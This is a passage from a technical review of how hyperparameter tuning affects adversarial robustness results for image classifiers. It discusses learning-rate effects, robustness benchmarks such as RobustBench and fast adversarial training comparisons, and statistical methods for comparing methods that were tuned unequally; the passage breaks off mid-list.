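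Zimmer and Karame's headline gains of up to 64% and 28% are percentage-point differences in accuracy between learning rates, not improvements over the default. The 64-point gain comes from an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a separate part of the data. Its accuracy under the transferred attack was 2% at the highest rates, 7% at the default and 66% at 0.001, so the gain over the default was 59 points. Under the query-based attack, the same ensemble's accuracy rose from 20% at the lowest rate to 48% at the default, so a user of the default would already have had the 28-point gain.

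### Why the best setting depends on the attack

Zimmer and Karame attribute the opposite trends to the smoothness of the loss, meaning how slowly its gradient changes as the image changes. Higher learning rates tend to lead training to weights around which the loss is flatter, and networks with such weights also tend to have a loss that is smoother with respect to the image. Measurements on 100 CIFAR-10 images supported this link.

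Smoothness helps against query-based attacks because an attacker needs a larger perturbation. Let c be the increase in loss needed to fool the network, g the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and σ its largest curvature. A result that Zimmer and Karame take from earlier work gives a minimum length for the perturbation:

$$\|\delta\|\ \ge\ \frac{c}{\|g\|}-\frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

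If c = 1 and the gradient has length 2, the minimum is 0.5 when σ = 0 but only 0.25 when σ = 1. Greater curvature therefore allows a successful attack with a smaller perturbation.

The success of a transferred attack depends on how closely the target resembles the attacker's substitute networks. The attack perturbs the input along the substitute's gradient, which helps only if the target's loss rises in a similar direction. Zimmer and Karame compared networks trained at different learning rates with a substitute trained at 0.1. The median cosine similarity of the gradients was about 0.25 at high learning rates and approached zero at low ones. When the similarity is near zero, the gradients are almost perpendicular, so a small step along the substitute's gradient barely changes the target's loss.

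Their theoretical argument about transferred attacks is weaker than these measurements. They derive an upper limit on the probability that an attack transfers and conclude that a less smooth target lowers it. But in the formula, greater curvature in the target raises the limit if everything else stays the same. The conclusion holds only if gradient similarity falls enough to outweigh this effect, which the formula alone does not establish.

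Low learning rates may therefore make a network different from the attacker's substitutes without making it robust to every allowed perturbation. At a rate of 0.0002, the CIFAR-10 network withstands the transferred attack on 49% of images but Square Attack on only 15%, so its robust accuracy is at most about 15%. An attacker who trained substitutes at the same low rate might do better than one who used default settings.

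A learning rate of 0.0008 is best on CIFAR-10 when networks are scored by the lower of their accuracies under the two attacks, although it is not the best rate against either attack alone. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of all four settings, using this kind of score together with clean accuracy. The table compares the network they selected with the default from the learning-rate experiment and with adversarial training.

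| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Under transferred attack | Under query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, default settings | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| Ordinary training, tuned settings | 87 | 51 | 30 |
| Adversarial training | 86 | 69 | 68 |

Tuning gained 51 points against the transferred attack and 4 against the query-based one, but adversarial training still did far better against both. Adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per network, while training with the recommended settings took only 41 epochs on average, not counting the compute used in the search that found those settings.

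The learning rate trends may not carry over to adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training directly reduces the loss on perturbed images, so the learning rate may affect smoothness less than in ordinary training. Testing this would require training such networks at several learning rates and measuring each one's robustness to transferred, query-based and gradient-based attacks.

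## Benchmarks that fix the training settings and benchmarks that fix only the attack

Robustness benchmarks fix the attack but differ in how much of the training they fix. RobustBench leaves training to whoever submits a network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares RobustBench's networks with standard ones of the same or a similar design. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) retrains networks with about twenty fast adversarial training methods, using one set of settings. Teymourian and colleagues use the same settings for their method, SORA, on every dataset and run rival methods mostly at their published defaults.

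| Project | Network and data | Training settings |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | Entrant's choice | Entrant's choice |
| Bunzel | Matched afterwards, exactly or approximately | Whatever each published network used |
| Pan and Yao | Same for every method | Same for every method, apart from each method's own coefficients |
| Teymourian and colleagues | Same for every method in a comparison | Each method's own defaults, with limited adjustments |

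### RobustBench and its leading entries

An entry to RobustBench is an already trained network. Croce and colleagues score it with AutoAttack at the perturbation radius set for its track, and they lower the score if someone finds a stronger attack. They exclude networks that make random choices while classifying, run an optimisation loop for each image or have gradients that are zero almost everywhere. These features can make an attack fail on a network that isn't robust.

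No rule covers architecture, training data, compute or hyperparameter search. The leaderboard lists each network's architecture and whether it used extra data, but not how many settings the entrant tried. According to Bunzel, 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 l-infinity entries used extra data. Extra data can raise robust accuracy considerably. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16 reached 57.20% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.88% with additional unlabelled images.

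The table gives the leading entry in each track in Bunzel's survey of July 2026, with accuracies in per cent.

| Track | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | WRN-94-16 | 93.60 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | WRN-70-16 | 95.51 | 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 75.13 | 44.78 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80 | 62.12 |

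All four use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after adversarial training, so their scores depend on both MeanSparse and how the original network was trained. The newest entry in any track dates from 2024, and the leaderboard does not include every published result. Wang, Li and colleagues had already reported 71.0% on ImageNet that year.

### The search behind a leading recipe

Gowal and colleagues' experiments show how much work can go into a leading recipe. They compared training losses, weight decays, training radii, batch sizes, activation functions, amounts of label smoothing, network sizes and ways of using unlabelled images, and trained two networks for each setting. Most of the gains were small. On a WRN-28-10, the gains from TRADES, weight averaging, a larger batch and the SiLU activation function, measured separately, sum to about 4.2 points, though the combined gain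 may differ.

An entrant who copies the recipe benefits from this search without having to run it. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, kept TRADES and a weight decay of 0.0005 for all their networks. These settings probably work well for wide residual networks, which Gowal and colleagues had used. Someone entering a different architecture has no comparable search to rely on, so the leaderboard may understate how robust that architecture can be.

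### The accuracy cost in VanillaBench

RobustBench does not show how accurate its networks would have been without adversarial training. Bunzel estimates the difference for all 186 networks in the four tracks by subtracting a standard network's clean accuracy from the robust network's. Bunzel did no training and took the standard accuracies from published papers and collections of trained networks.

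One reference is the best standard network on the same dataset. Another is a standard network with the same architecture, which was available for 90 of the robust networks. For 94 more, Bunzel used a related architecture with a known accuracy as a proxy. Two had no match. The table gives the average difference in percentage points.

| Track | Robust networks | Against the best standard network | Against exact and proxy matches | Against exact matches only |
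|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 98 | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 38 | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 30 | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Comparisons with the best standard network are weak evidence about adversarial training itself, because the networks also differ in design, size and pre-training. The matched comparisons are more useful, but some of the proxies are poor. The proxy for WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10 is WRN-40-8, which has an accuracy of 95.34%. WRN-28-10, which is also smaller than WRN-70-16, has 96.0%, so using WRN-40-8 probably understates the accuracy lost by training for robustness. The leading l2 entry appears to beat its standard counterpart by 0.17 points, but it would trail WRN-28-10 by 0.49.

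The CIFAR-100 proxies seem to contain an error in the other direction. Bunzel puts the leading entry, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. The proxy's accuracy must then be 95.34%, which is exactly the figure for WRN-40-8 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 reference for WRN-28-10 is 80.75%, which is 5.62 points above the entry. The average over exact matches is therefore safer for this track, although it covers only ten networks.

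Even exactly matched networks may not have had equally good training. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the original V1 weights from torchvision, a library of trained networks, instead of the V2 weights from an improved recipe. Torchvision lists ResNet-50 at 76.1% accuracy with V1 and 80.9% with V2, so using V2 would increase the apparent accuracy loss from robust training by almost 5 points for that architecture. Many of the robust networks, by contrast, come from later work with longer training, better starting weights or more data.

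The term "exact" is also loose on ImageNet. All 30 networks count as exact matches, but some, like those of Singh and colleagues, have a modified first layer, and Bunzel compares them with the unmodified design. One network has 0.39 points more clean accuracy than its match, which more likely comes from a better training recipe than from adversarial training.

Bunzel describes the matched comparison as isolating the effect of adversarial training. The comparison removes much of the difference in architecture, but the two networks' tuning shortfalls still affect the result. Undertuning the standard network makes the performance lost to adversarial training look too small, while undertuning the robust network makes it look too large. Training both versions in one codebase, with a separate hyperparameter search for each, would give a better estimate. Bunzel proposes evaluating both under a single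 protocol and training standard versions of the architectures that now need proxies.

### One recipe for twenty methods

Pan and Yao address a different weakness of leaderboards. Fast adversarial training methods often use different networks, schedules and data, so a higher score may be due entirely to those differences. Pan and Yao rewrote the methods in one codebase and prohibited outside and synthetic data. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the similar PreActResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet.

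Every method trains for 100 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.1, a one-cycle schedule, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a batch size of 128. The recipe also includes random crops and flips, weight averaging and strong label smoothing. Pan and Yao avoid selecting checkpoints on the test images by holding out some training images and keeping the checkpoint that scores best on them under 10-step PGD. They average three runs.

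They do not explain how they chose these settings or report any search over them. The weight decay is the value that worked best for PGD training and TRADES in earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, but it may not be the best for twenty other methods. The shared learning rate is a clearer problem, because Wong and colleagues had recommended a much lower maximum rate of 0.04 for "free" adversarial training.

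A technique can help one method more than another, even if every method uses it. Pan and Yao argue that weight averaging and label smoothing give no method an advantage because all methods use them. In their benchmark, PGD training reached 50.49% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with averaging and 44.33% without it. The run with averaging beats all 19 fast methods, but 15 of them score higher than the run without it, one by only 0.01 points. No other method has a run without averaging, so the benchmark does not show how much each one gains.

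The rest of the recipe also seems to weaken the version without averaging. Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% with a ResNet-18 and no averaging, about 4 points more. Choosing a checkpoint on the test images would probably add far less than that.

The shared settings could also favour methods that Pan and Yao know well. Pan was the lead author of LIET, FGSM-UAP, FGSM-CUAP and FGSM-FUAP, and all four are among the six best fast methods under AutoAttack on each of the three datasets. These four may be better methods, but if Pan and Yao started from a recipe developed for those four, the other methods were at a disadvantage. A separate hyperparameter search for each method, like the one Mao and colleagues ran for certified training, would help distinguish these explanations.

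### Two benchmarks with different rankings

Pan and Yao do not compare their rankings with those in the original papers, but Teymourian and colleagues tested many of the same methods on a ResNet-18 in the same year. They used a cyclic learning rate and do not mention weight averaging or label smoothing. The table gives the average AutoAttack scores from both studies, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao | CIFAR-10, Teymourian and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Pan and Yao | CIFAR-100, Teymourian and colleagues |
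|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuAT | 50.10 | 18.60 | 14.41 | 22.19 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 42.49 | 25.37 | 20.97 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 43.96 | 24.86 | 21.81 |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94 | 42.61 | 25.00 | 20.96 |
| "Free" training | 44.34 | 42.10 | 21.76 | 19.47 |
| Wong and colleagues' method | 43.09 | 14.15 | 21.42 | 0.00 |
| Plain one-step training | 37.28 | 0.00 | 16.62 | 0.00 |
| ELLE | 32.46 | 40.33 | 21.21 | 19.69 |

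NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, changes rank the most. Among these eight methods, it ranks first on CIFAR-10 and last on CIFAR-100 in Pan and Yao's results, but third from last on CIFAR-10 and first on CIFAR-100 in the other results.

NuAT's penalty weight may explain much of the difference on CIFAR-100. Teymourian and colleagues found that the usual value of 4 works for about ten classes but makes training collapse when there are more, so they lowered it to 1 for CIFAR-100. If Pan and Yao kept the usual value, their benchmark measured NuAT at a setting that does not suit the dataset. Their results fit this explanation, since NuAT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 14.39 points across three runs.

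NuAT's low score on CIFAR-10, which puts it near the bottom of the ranking, is an average over unstable runs with a standard deviation of 19.21 points. When Teymourian and colleagues made a small change of architecture, to PreActResNet-18, NuAT scored 45.90% with a standard deviation of 0.09 and beat all the other single-step methods.

The stopping rule probably explains another difference. Plain one-step training normally collapses, and it scored zero in Teymourian and colleagues' experiments. It scored 37.28% in Pan and Yao's benchmark, most likely because they saved a checkpoint from before the collapse. Their stopping rule applies to every method but helps the unstable ones most.

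Testing with 10-step PGD doesn't always reveal a failure. In Pan and Yao's runs, ELLE, which penalises a loss that curves sharply near an image, averaged 50.74% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images under this attack, with a standard deviation of 3.46 points. Under AutoAttack, the average was 32.46% and the standard deviation was 25.27 points, about what two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give.

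Pan and Yao write that rankings are broadly preserved across datasets. This holds for several of the stable methods, but NuAT falls from the best fast method on CIFAR-10 to the worst on the other two datasets, and ELLE rises from last on CIFAR-10 to sixth among the fast methods on Tiny ImageNet.

### Why performance at default settings matters

Pass counts and training times support the argument of Teymourian and colleagues that a long hyperparameter search defeats the purpose of a fast method. By their count, ten-step PGD training needs 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch, while most single-step methods need two of each. Six runs of such a single-step method therefore need more passes than one PGD run. In Pan and Yao's timings on CIFAR-10, three runs of LIET take longer than one run of PGD training.

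PGD training also usually produces more robust networks. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of colorectal tissue, a PreActResNet-18 trained with PGD reached 50.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.54% for one trained with SORA. Someone who has enough computation for six single-step runs on this dataset would do better to use it for one PGD run.

Performance at default settings is therefore worth measuring in its own right. For a user who will train once on a new dataset without tuning, the tuning shortfall is part of the method's performance, so a method with a small shortfall can be a better choice than one that scores higher when tuned.

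The argument is weaker when the results of one hyperparameter search are used for many training runs. A company that retrains the same network every month can spread the search's compute over all those runs, so a method that scores well when tuned but poorly with default settings may be the better choice. Mendes and colleagues showed that searches can also use shorter runs.

### How SORA avoids a search

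SORA tries to keep the shortfall small by adjusting the training attack automatically. Teymourian and colleagues found that after single-step training collapses, a network may resist perturbations of the size used in training but fail on smaller ones in the same direction. They attribute this partly to the fixed size of the attack step, so SORA varies it. For each batch, the method works as follows:

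1. Add random noise to the images and compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
2. Move each pixel value in the direction that raises the loss, by a random amount between 0 and α*.
3. Update the weights using the perturbed images. The same computation also gives g′, the pixel gradient after the move.
4. Use g and g′ to choose α* for a later batch.

The rule for the maximum step is

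$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big)$$

where v is a moving average of sign(g)·g′/‖g‖₁, and α* equals α_max if v is 1 or more. When the loss is close to linear, the gradient hardly changes during the move, v stays near 1 and the attack uses the largest step. When the loss curves sharply, v falls and the step shrinks. Since training needs both gradients anyway, the adjustment costs almost nothing.

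Teymourian and colleagues set α₀ = 0.02 and α_max to twice the perturbation radius. At a radius of 8/255, the step begins to shrink when v drops below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10 this rarely happens after the first few batches, so SORA trains almost entirely with the maximum step. On PathMNIST, SORA adjusts the step throughout training.

### Whether the defaults favour SORA

SORA's largest advantage is on PathMNIST, where it scored 35.54% under AutoAttack with PreActResNet-18, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. N-FGSM starts its attack from stronger random noise than earlier methods. Teymourian and colleagues also varied the settings of several methods. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under 10-step PGD.

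| Method | Settings tried | Default | Best found | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORA | 27 | 45.56 | 46.85 | 1.29 |
| ELLE | 6 | 40.52 | 44.21 | 3.69 |
| N-FGSM | 7 | 18.84 | 37.08 | 18.24 |
| ZeroGrad | 5 | 5.69 | 16.42 | 10.73 |
| GradAlign | 5 | 0.78 | 8.65 | 7.87 |

Halving N-FGSM's step size nearly doubled its score on PathMNIST but lowered it from 48.73% to 39.84% on CIFAR-10. Teymourian and colleagues conclude that no single group of N-FGSM settings works well on both datasets. Their main comparison still uses the default step size, so the gap of more than 33 points under AutoAttack includes a large loss from not tuning N-FGSM.

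SORA's default, however, comes partly from PathMNIST itself, while most of its rivals' defaults come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Teymourian and colleagues calibrated α₀ and the speed of the moving average on PathMNIST because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were too easy to show any effect. On CIFAR-10, SORA scores 48.70% with α₀ = 0.02 and 48.51% with α₀ = 0.05, so a researcher tuning only on CIFAR-10 could have chosen either. On PathMNIST, the same change lowers the score from 45.56% to 19.90%, about what N-FGSM scores with its default. SORA's small shortfall on PathMNIST is therefore weak evidence that its settings will suit a new dataset.

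TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale images of kidney cells, is a fairer test because Teymourian and colleagues did not tune any method further on it. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent.

| Network | N-FGSM | SORA |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 57.47 / 48.15 | 58.86 / 47.06 |
| ResNet-18 | 57.38 / 48.40 | 58.71 / 47.36 |
| WRN-28-10 | 57.69 / 47.76 | 60.68 / 45.92 |
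| SENet-18 | 57.21 / 48.56 | 57.90 / 48.21 |

On TissueMNIST, N-FGSM is slightly more robust than SORA on all four networks, by 0.35 to 1.84 points, while SORA has higher clean accuracy. SORA's large lead on PathMNIST therefore does not carry over. The small perturbation radius, 3/255, may be one reason. But several other methods still failed at this radius. With PreActResNet-18, ZeroGrad scored 0.01% and Wong and colleagues' method scored 0.12%, so the dataset can be used to distinguish default settings that transfer from those that don't.

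Without extra tuning, SORA had mixed results on other datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, SORA and N-FGSM were within half a point of each other on three networks, but on WRN-28-10 SORA scored 14.31% and N-FGSM 16.58%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset, SORA led N-FGSM by 3.04 points and had 7.88 points more clean accuracy, although each figure comes from a single run. These results contradict the claim that SORA always matches or beats the best fast method. They support using it when there is no time for a hyperparameter search, because it never collapsed in these tests and its robust accuracy was usually close to that of the best alternative.

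## How to compare robustness results when tuning was unequal

Scores from two unequally tuned networks can still show which is more robust if the gap between the scores is larger than any plausible difference in how much each network would gain from a hyperparameter search. Judging this requires estimates of those gains and of how much scores vary by chance. Most of the methods for this come from other areas of machine learning, where researchers faced the same problem earlier.

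### Precedents from language models and metric learning

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) retuned three kinds of network that predict the next word of a text. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) dates from 1997. The recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, a design found by automated search, were newer and had better published results than the LSTM. The table gives perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, for networks with 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts the text, so lower is better.

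| Network | Best earlier result | After retuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

The LSTM went from last to first. Melis and colleagues think the RHN gained less because its designers had already tuned it more. Melis and colleagues also changed parts of the networks' structure, so the improvements overstate the effect of tuning alone. They could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but another group's LSTM reached a perplexity of 57.3 at about the same time.

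Copying settings from one dataset to another also made results worse. A one-layer LSTM with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2, a text collection about twice as large. That is worse than the tuned RHN (75.6) and the tuned NAS network (69.8). With settings tuned on Wikitext-2, the same LSTM reached 65.9 and beat both.

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found a similar pattern in metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. Many papers had reported improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues tuned each of 14 methods with 50 rounds of automated search and averaged ten final runs. They scored each method by how often a test image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class. On CUB200, a set of bird photographs, the contrastive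 loss scored highest, at 68.13%, although its lead was within the margin of error. It trailed the best newer method by 3.74 points on photographs of cars and by 3.08 points on photographs of products.

The older methods had looked weak partly because a 2016 implementation used only a small fraction of the image pairs in each batch. It also set the main hyperparameter of the triplet loss, another older method, to 1, when the best value was around 0.1. Instead of rerunning the methods, most later papers quoted low scores that seem to come from this implementation. Newer methods had other advantages, such as stronger networks and settings chosen on test images, so tuning explains only part of the gains that disappeared. Musgrave and colleagues' comparison used a batch size of 32 for every method. FastAP did poorly at that size but caught up with the rest when they raised it to 256 on CUB200.

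Under-tuned baselines are still a problem. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimizers for training language models and attributes many claimed speed-ups to insufficient tuning. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternative was only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice.

### The expected best score after n trials

A longer hyperparameter search tends to find a higher score even if the network is no better. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed reporting the expected best score for every number of trials up to the number run.

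Suppose that each trial draws its settings at random, and let F(v) be the probability that one trial scores v or less. The best of n trials scores v or less only if all of them do. Since the trials are independent, this has probability F(v)ⁿ, and the expected best score is

$$E_n=\int v\,d\big[F(v)^n\big]$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals μ + cₙσ, where cₙ depends only on the number of trials. The last row of the table applies this formula to a network whose trials average 50% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points.

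| Trials | 1 | 3 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cₙ | 0 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 2.51 |
| Expected best score (%) | 50.0 | 51.7 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 55.0 |

If one researcher tuned this network with 10 trials and another with 50, the second would on average report a score 1.4 points higher. Many published improvements in robust accuracy are no larger.

Real scores are rarely normal, because some settings make adversarial training collapse. It is safer to estimate the curve from the scores themselves. With B trials, sorted from the lowest score v₍₁₎ to the highest v₍B₎, the average best score over all possible groups of n trials is

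$$\hat E_n=\sum_{j=n}^{B}\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\,v_{(j)}$$

For five trials that score 44, 46, 49, 51 and 52, the average is 48.4 and the expected best of two is 50.5. Dodge and colleagues' original formula gives 50.1 because it lets the same trial appear twice in a group. Tang, Lee and colleagues proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) that the original formula underestimates the expected best on average and that the one above is unbiased. In one of their simulations, with 25 trials per network, the bias reversed the ranking of two text classifiers for budgets of 20 trials or more.

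Tang, Lee and colleagues also tested confidence intervals made by resampling the trials. For the best of 20 trials, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) derives confidence bands that do reach their stated coverage, and recommends the median of the best score over the mean. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares the formulas by mean squared error as well as bias, because a slightly biased estimate can be closer to the truth if it varies less.

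Which of two methods scores higher can depend on the number of hyperparameter trials. When Dodge and colleagues classified sentences by sentiment, logistic regression had the higher expected score for up to about ten trials, and a convolutional network did after that. A comparison based on five trials could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one based on fifty, even if neither contained a mistake.

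### Variation from seeds and data

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much scores vary by chance on five standard tasks by repeating training 200 times for each source of randomness. Resampling the data changed the scores most. New random starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and repeating the whole hyperparameter search produced about as much as new weights did. None of the tasks involved adversarial training, so the proportions may differ for robust accuracy.

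The size of the test set explains much of the variation from data. If a network's true robust accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n independent images has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a robust accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and 1.6 points on 1,000 images. Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because only the images on which their results differ affect the gap between them. If only network A withstands the attack on 700 of 10,000 images and only network B does on another 600, A leads by 1 point, with a standard error of √1,300 / 10,000, or about 0.36 points.

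Repeating a run with new seeds does not average out the luck of the search that chose its settings. If k runs share one search result and their scores have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

As k grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches ρσ². Bouthillier and colleagues found that varying only the starting weights never gave a more precise estimate than about two complete repetitions of the search and training, which corresponds to a ρ of about one half. Varying the data and every other source of randomness except the search worked much better, and took 21 hours for 100 repetitions, compared with 1,070 when they repeated the search each time.

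They recommend calling A better than B only if the probability that A wins a paired run is clearly above 50% and plausibly at least 75%. In their simulations, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements, while comparing single runs missed about 75%. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a 75% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 0.95 standard deviations. Gowal and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.23 points between repeated runs, which makes that lead only 0.22 points. Tuning shortfalls of 2 or 3 points are about ten times larger, so the training recipe is usually a bigger source of error in robustness comparisons than the random seed.

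Seed variation also inflates the best score in a search. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) contains a short proof that the best of several noisy measurements is, on average, higher than a typical one. How much of the winner's lead is real depends on how much the settings matter. If differences between settings have standard deviation σ_h, seeds add σ_s and both are normal, retraining the winner with a new seed preserves on average a fraction

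$$\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

of its lead over the mean. With σ_s = 0.23 points, the fraction is 99% for a wide search in which σ_h is 2 points, but only 63% for a fine search in which σ_h is 0.3. Small gains from fine-tuning a good recipe therefore need fresh runs to confirm them.

### Putting limits on the difference

The difference between two networks at their best settings is the reported difference plus S(A) − S(B), the difference between their tuning shortfalls. Suppose a new network A scores 3 points below a well-known network B. Nobody has tuned A, so its shortfall could be anywhere from 0 to 6 points. Many researchers have tuned B, so its shortfall is at most 1 point. The difference at the best settings is then −3 + 0 − 1 = −4 points in the worst case for A and −3 + 6 − 0 = +3 points in the best case, so the reported scores do not show which network can be made more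 robust.

The next table shows how further tuning would narrow the range.

| New information | S(A) | S(B) | A's lead at best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 6 | 0 to 1 | −4 to +3 |
| Full tuning of B gains 0.5 points | 0 to 6 | 0.5 | −3.5 to +2.5 |
| A few trials on A gain 2 points | 2 to 6 | 0 to 1 | −2 to +3 |
| A few trials on A gain 4.5 points | 4.5 to 6 | 0 to 1 | +0.5 to +3 |

Tuning B further barely improves the comparison, because most of the uncertainty is about A. A researcher with a small tuning budget should use it on the network whose shortfall is less certain, even though this makes the tuning effort unequal.

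The direction of the result also matters. If A had scored 3 points higher than B with no tuning, it would lead by 2 to 9 points at the best settings, so we could safely conclude that A is more robust. Dodge and colleagues similarly argue that a larger search budget may explain a network's lead, whereas a network that wins with the smaller budget would still win if it had more.

The upper limit on each shortfall is the least certain part of this method. If a search gains 2 points, the shortfall is at least about 2, but no search can prove that better settings don't exist. Earlier retuning results give a rough idea of how large a shortfall can be. Changing weight decay alone gained 3 to 6 points for PGD training on CIFAR-10, and replacing a vision transformer's whole recipe on ImageNet gained 13. An upper limit of 6 points would therefore be too low for an unfamiliar architecture trained with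 settings made for another. When the gap between two methods is small, even a modest upper limit leaves it unclear which is more robust. For example, PGD training's 0.65-point lead over TRADES vanished at equal weight decay.

Random variation widens the range further. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points, so extending the range of −4 to +3 by two standard deviations on each side gives about −4.7 to +3.7.

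### Four ways to deal with unequal tuning

Researchers can use one recipe for both networks, test a few changes to it, give both networks the same number of search trials, or tune both as far as possible. The table gives illustrative GPU hours for each option with two networks the size of WRN-34-10. It assumes 1, 5, 20 or 300 runs per network, depending on the option, and 32 GPU hours per run, the average in Wu and colleagues' search over λ. Kaulen and colleagues trained 300 networks for each certified method.

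| Approach | Runs | GPU hours | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared recipe | 2 | 64 | Which network does better with this recipe? |
| Small sensitivity sweep | 10 | 320 | Does the order hold when the settings change somewhat? |
| Equal search budgets | 40 | 1,280 | Which network does better after 20 trials? |
| Full tuning of both | 600 | 19,200 | Which network can reach the higher score? |

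Training every network with one shared recipe takes the least compute and is the easiest approach to reproduce. It suits a reader who will use that recipe without changes. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) separates the performance lost by using one configuration on every task from how easy an optimizer is to tune on a single task. It tests 100 settings of each of four optimizers on nine tasks. The median setting of DiLoCo had a speed-up score of 0.427, compared with 0.063 for Muon and zero for the other two. A robustness benchmark could likewise report the median score over a range of settings, to show how a network performs with a recipe that nobody chose for it.

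A benchmark can fix the amount of tuning in its rules. The AlgoPerf competition for training algorithms, described in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), had one set of rules for entries with external tuning and another for entries that tune themselves. But a comparison with equal numbers of trials can still be unfair. Dodge and colleagues point out that researchers know better search ranges for familiar methods, which makes each trial more useful. Trials can also take different amounts of time. In their sentiment experiment, one trial took 39 seconds for the convolutional network and 1.56 seconds for logistic regression, on different hardware. Plotting the expected best score against both trials and GPU hours lets readers choose the comparison that matters to them. If one network's curve is still rising at the end, that network is probably further below the score it would reach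 with full tuning.

**Full tuning of both.** Only this approach directly estimates the difference at the best settings, and it is out of reach for most robustness papers, even with cheaper training attacks to screen the settings. Melis and colleagues used about 1,500 trials to tune one network with six main settings. A full grid with five values for each would have needed 5⁶ = 15,625. (They write that it would need nearly 8,000, apparently because they calculated 6⁵.)

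For most papers, a small sensitivity sweep gives the most information for the compute it takes. It could test the default recipe plus one higher and one lower value for each of two influential settings, which makes five runs per network. Weight decay and the learning rate are good candidates, or λ for TRADES. The values should be far enough apart to matter, such as half and double the default. If the best result is at the edge of the range, the sweep should continue in that direction.

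A clear gain in such a sweep shows that the default was unsuitable and that the shortfall is at least as large as the gain. A flat result is weaker evidence that there is no large shortfall, because changing one setting at a time misses gains that require two changes together, and a much better recipe may lie well outside the range. For the LSTM, most settings close to the best ones gave a perplexity within 3 of the best, but the settings copied to Wikitext-2 were more than 10 away.

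### Which images and which attack should choose the settings

Researchers should choose settings on validation images kept apart from training and testing, since choosing them on test images inflates the final score. For CIFAR-10, *Does simple trump complex?* sets aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. At 50% robust accuracy, a score on 5,000 images has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so settings that differ by a few tenths of a point are effectively tied. Both networks should use the same validation images, which makes the comparison more precise. Bouthillier and colleagues prefer several random splits to a single fixed one when researchers have the resources for them.

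The validation images must come from the dataset in the final comparison. Frequency-flipped CIFAR-10, for example, needs flipped validation images.

Retraining the chosen recipe with new seeds after the search removes most of the benefit of a lucky run. Melis and colleagues did this and found that the tuner's best validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average of the new runs. They concluded that the tuner had fitted noise only to a limited degree, and they treated a perplexity gap of 1.0 as reliable. If the validation images came from the original training set, the final runs can include them again, as long as every network gets the same treatment.

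The search should maximise robust accuracy, not clean accuracy, under the same norm and radius as the final test. Running AutoAttack on every trial is expensive, so a practical compromise has three stages:

1. Score every trial with multi-step PGD on the validation images.
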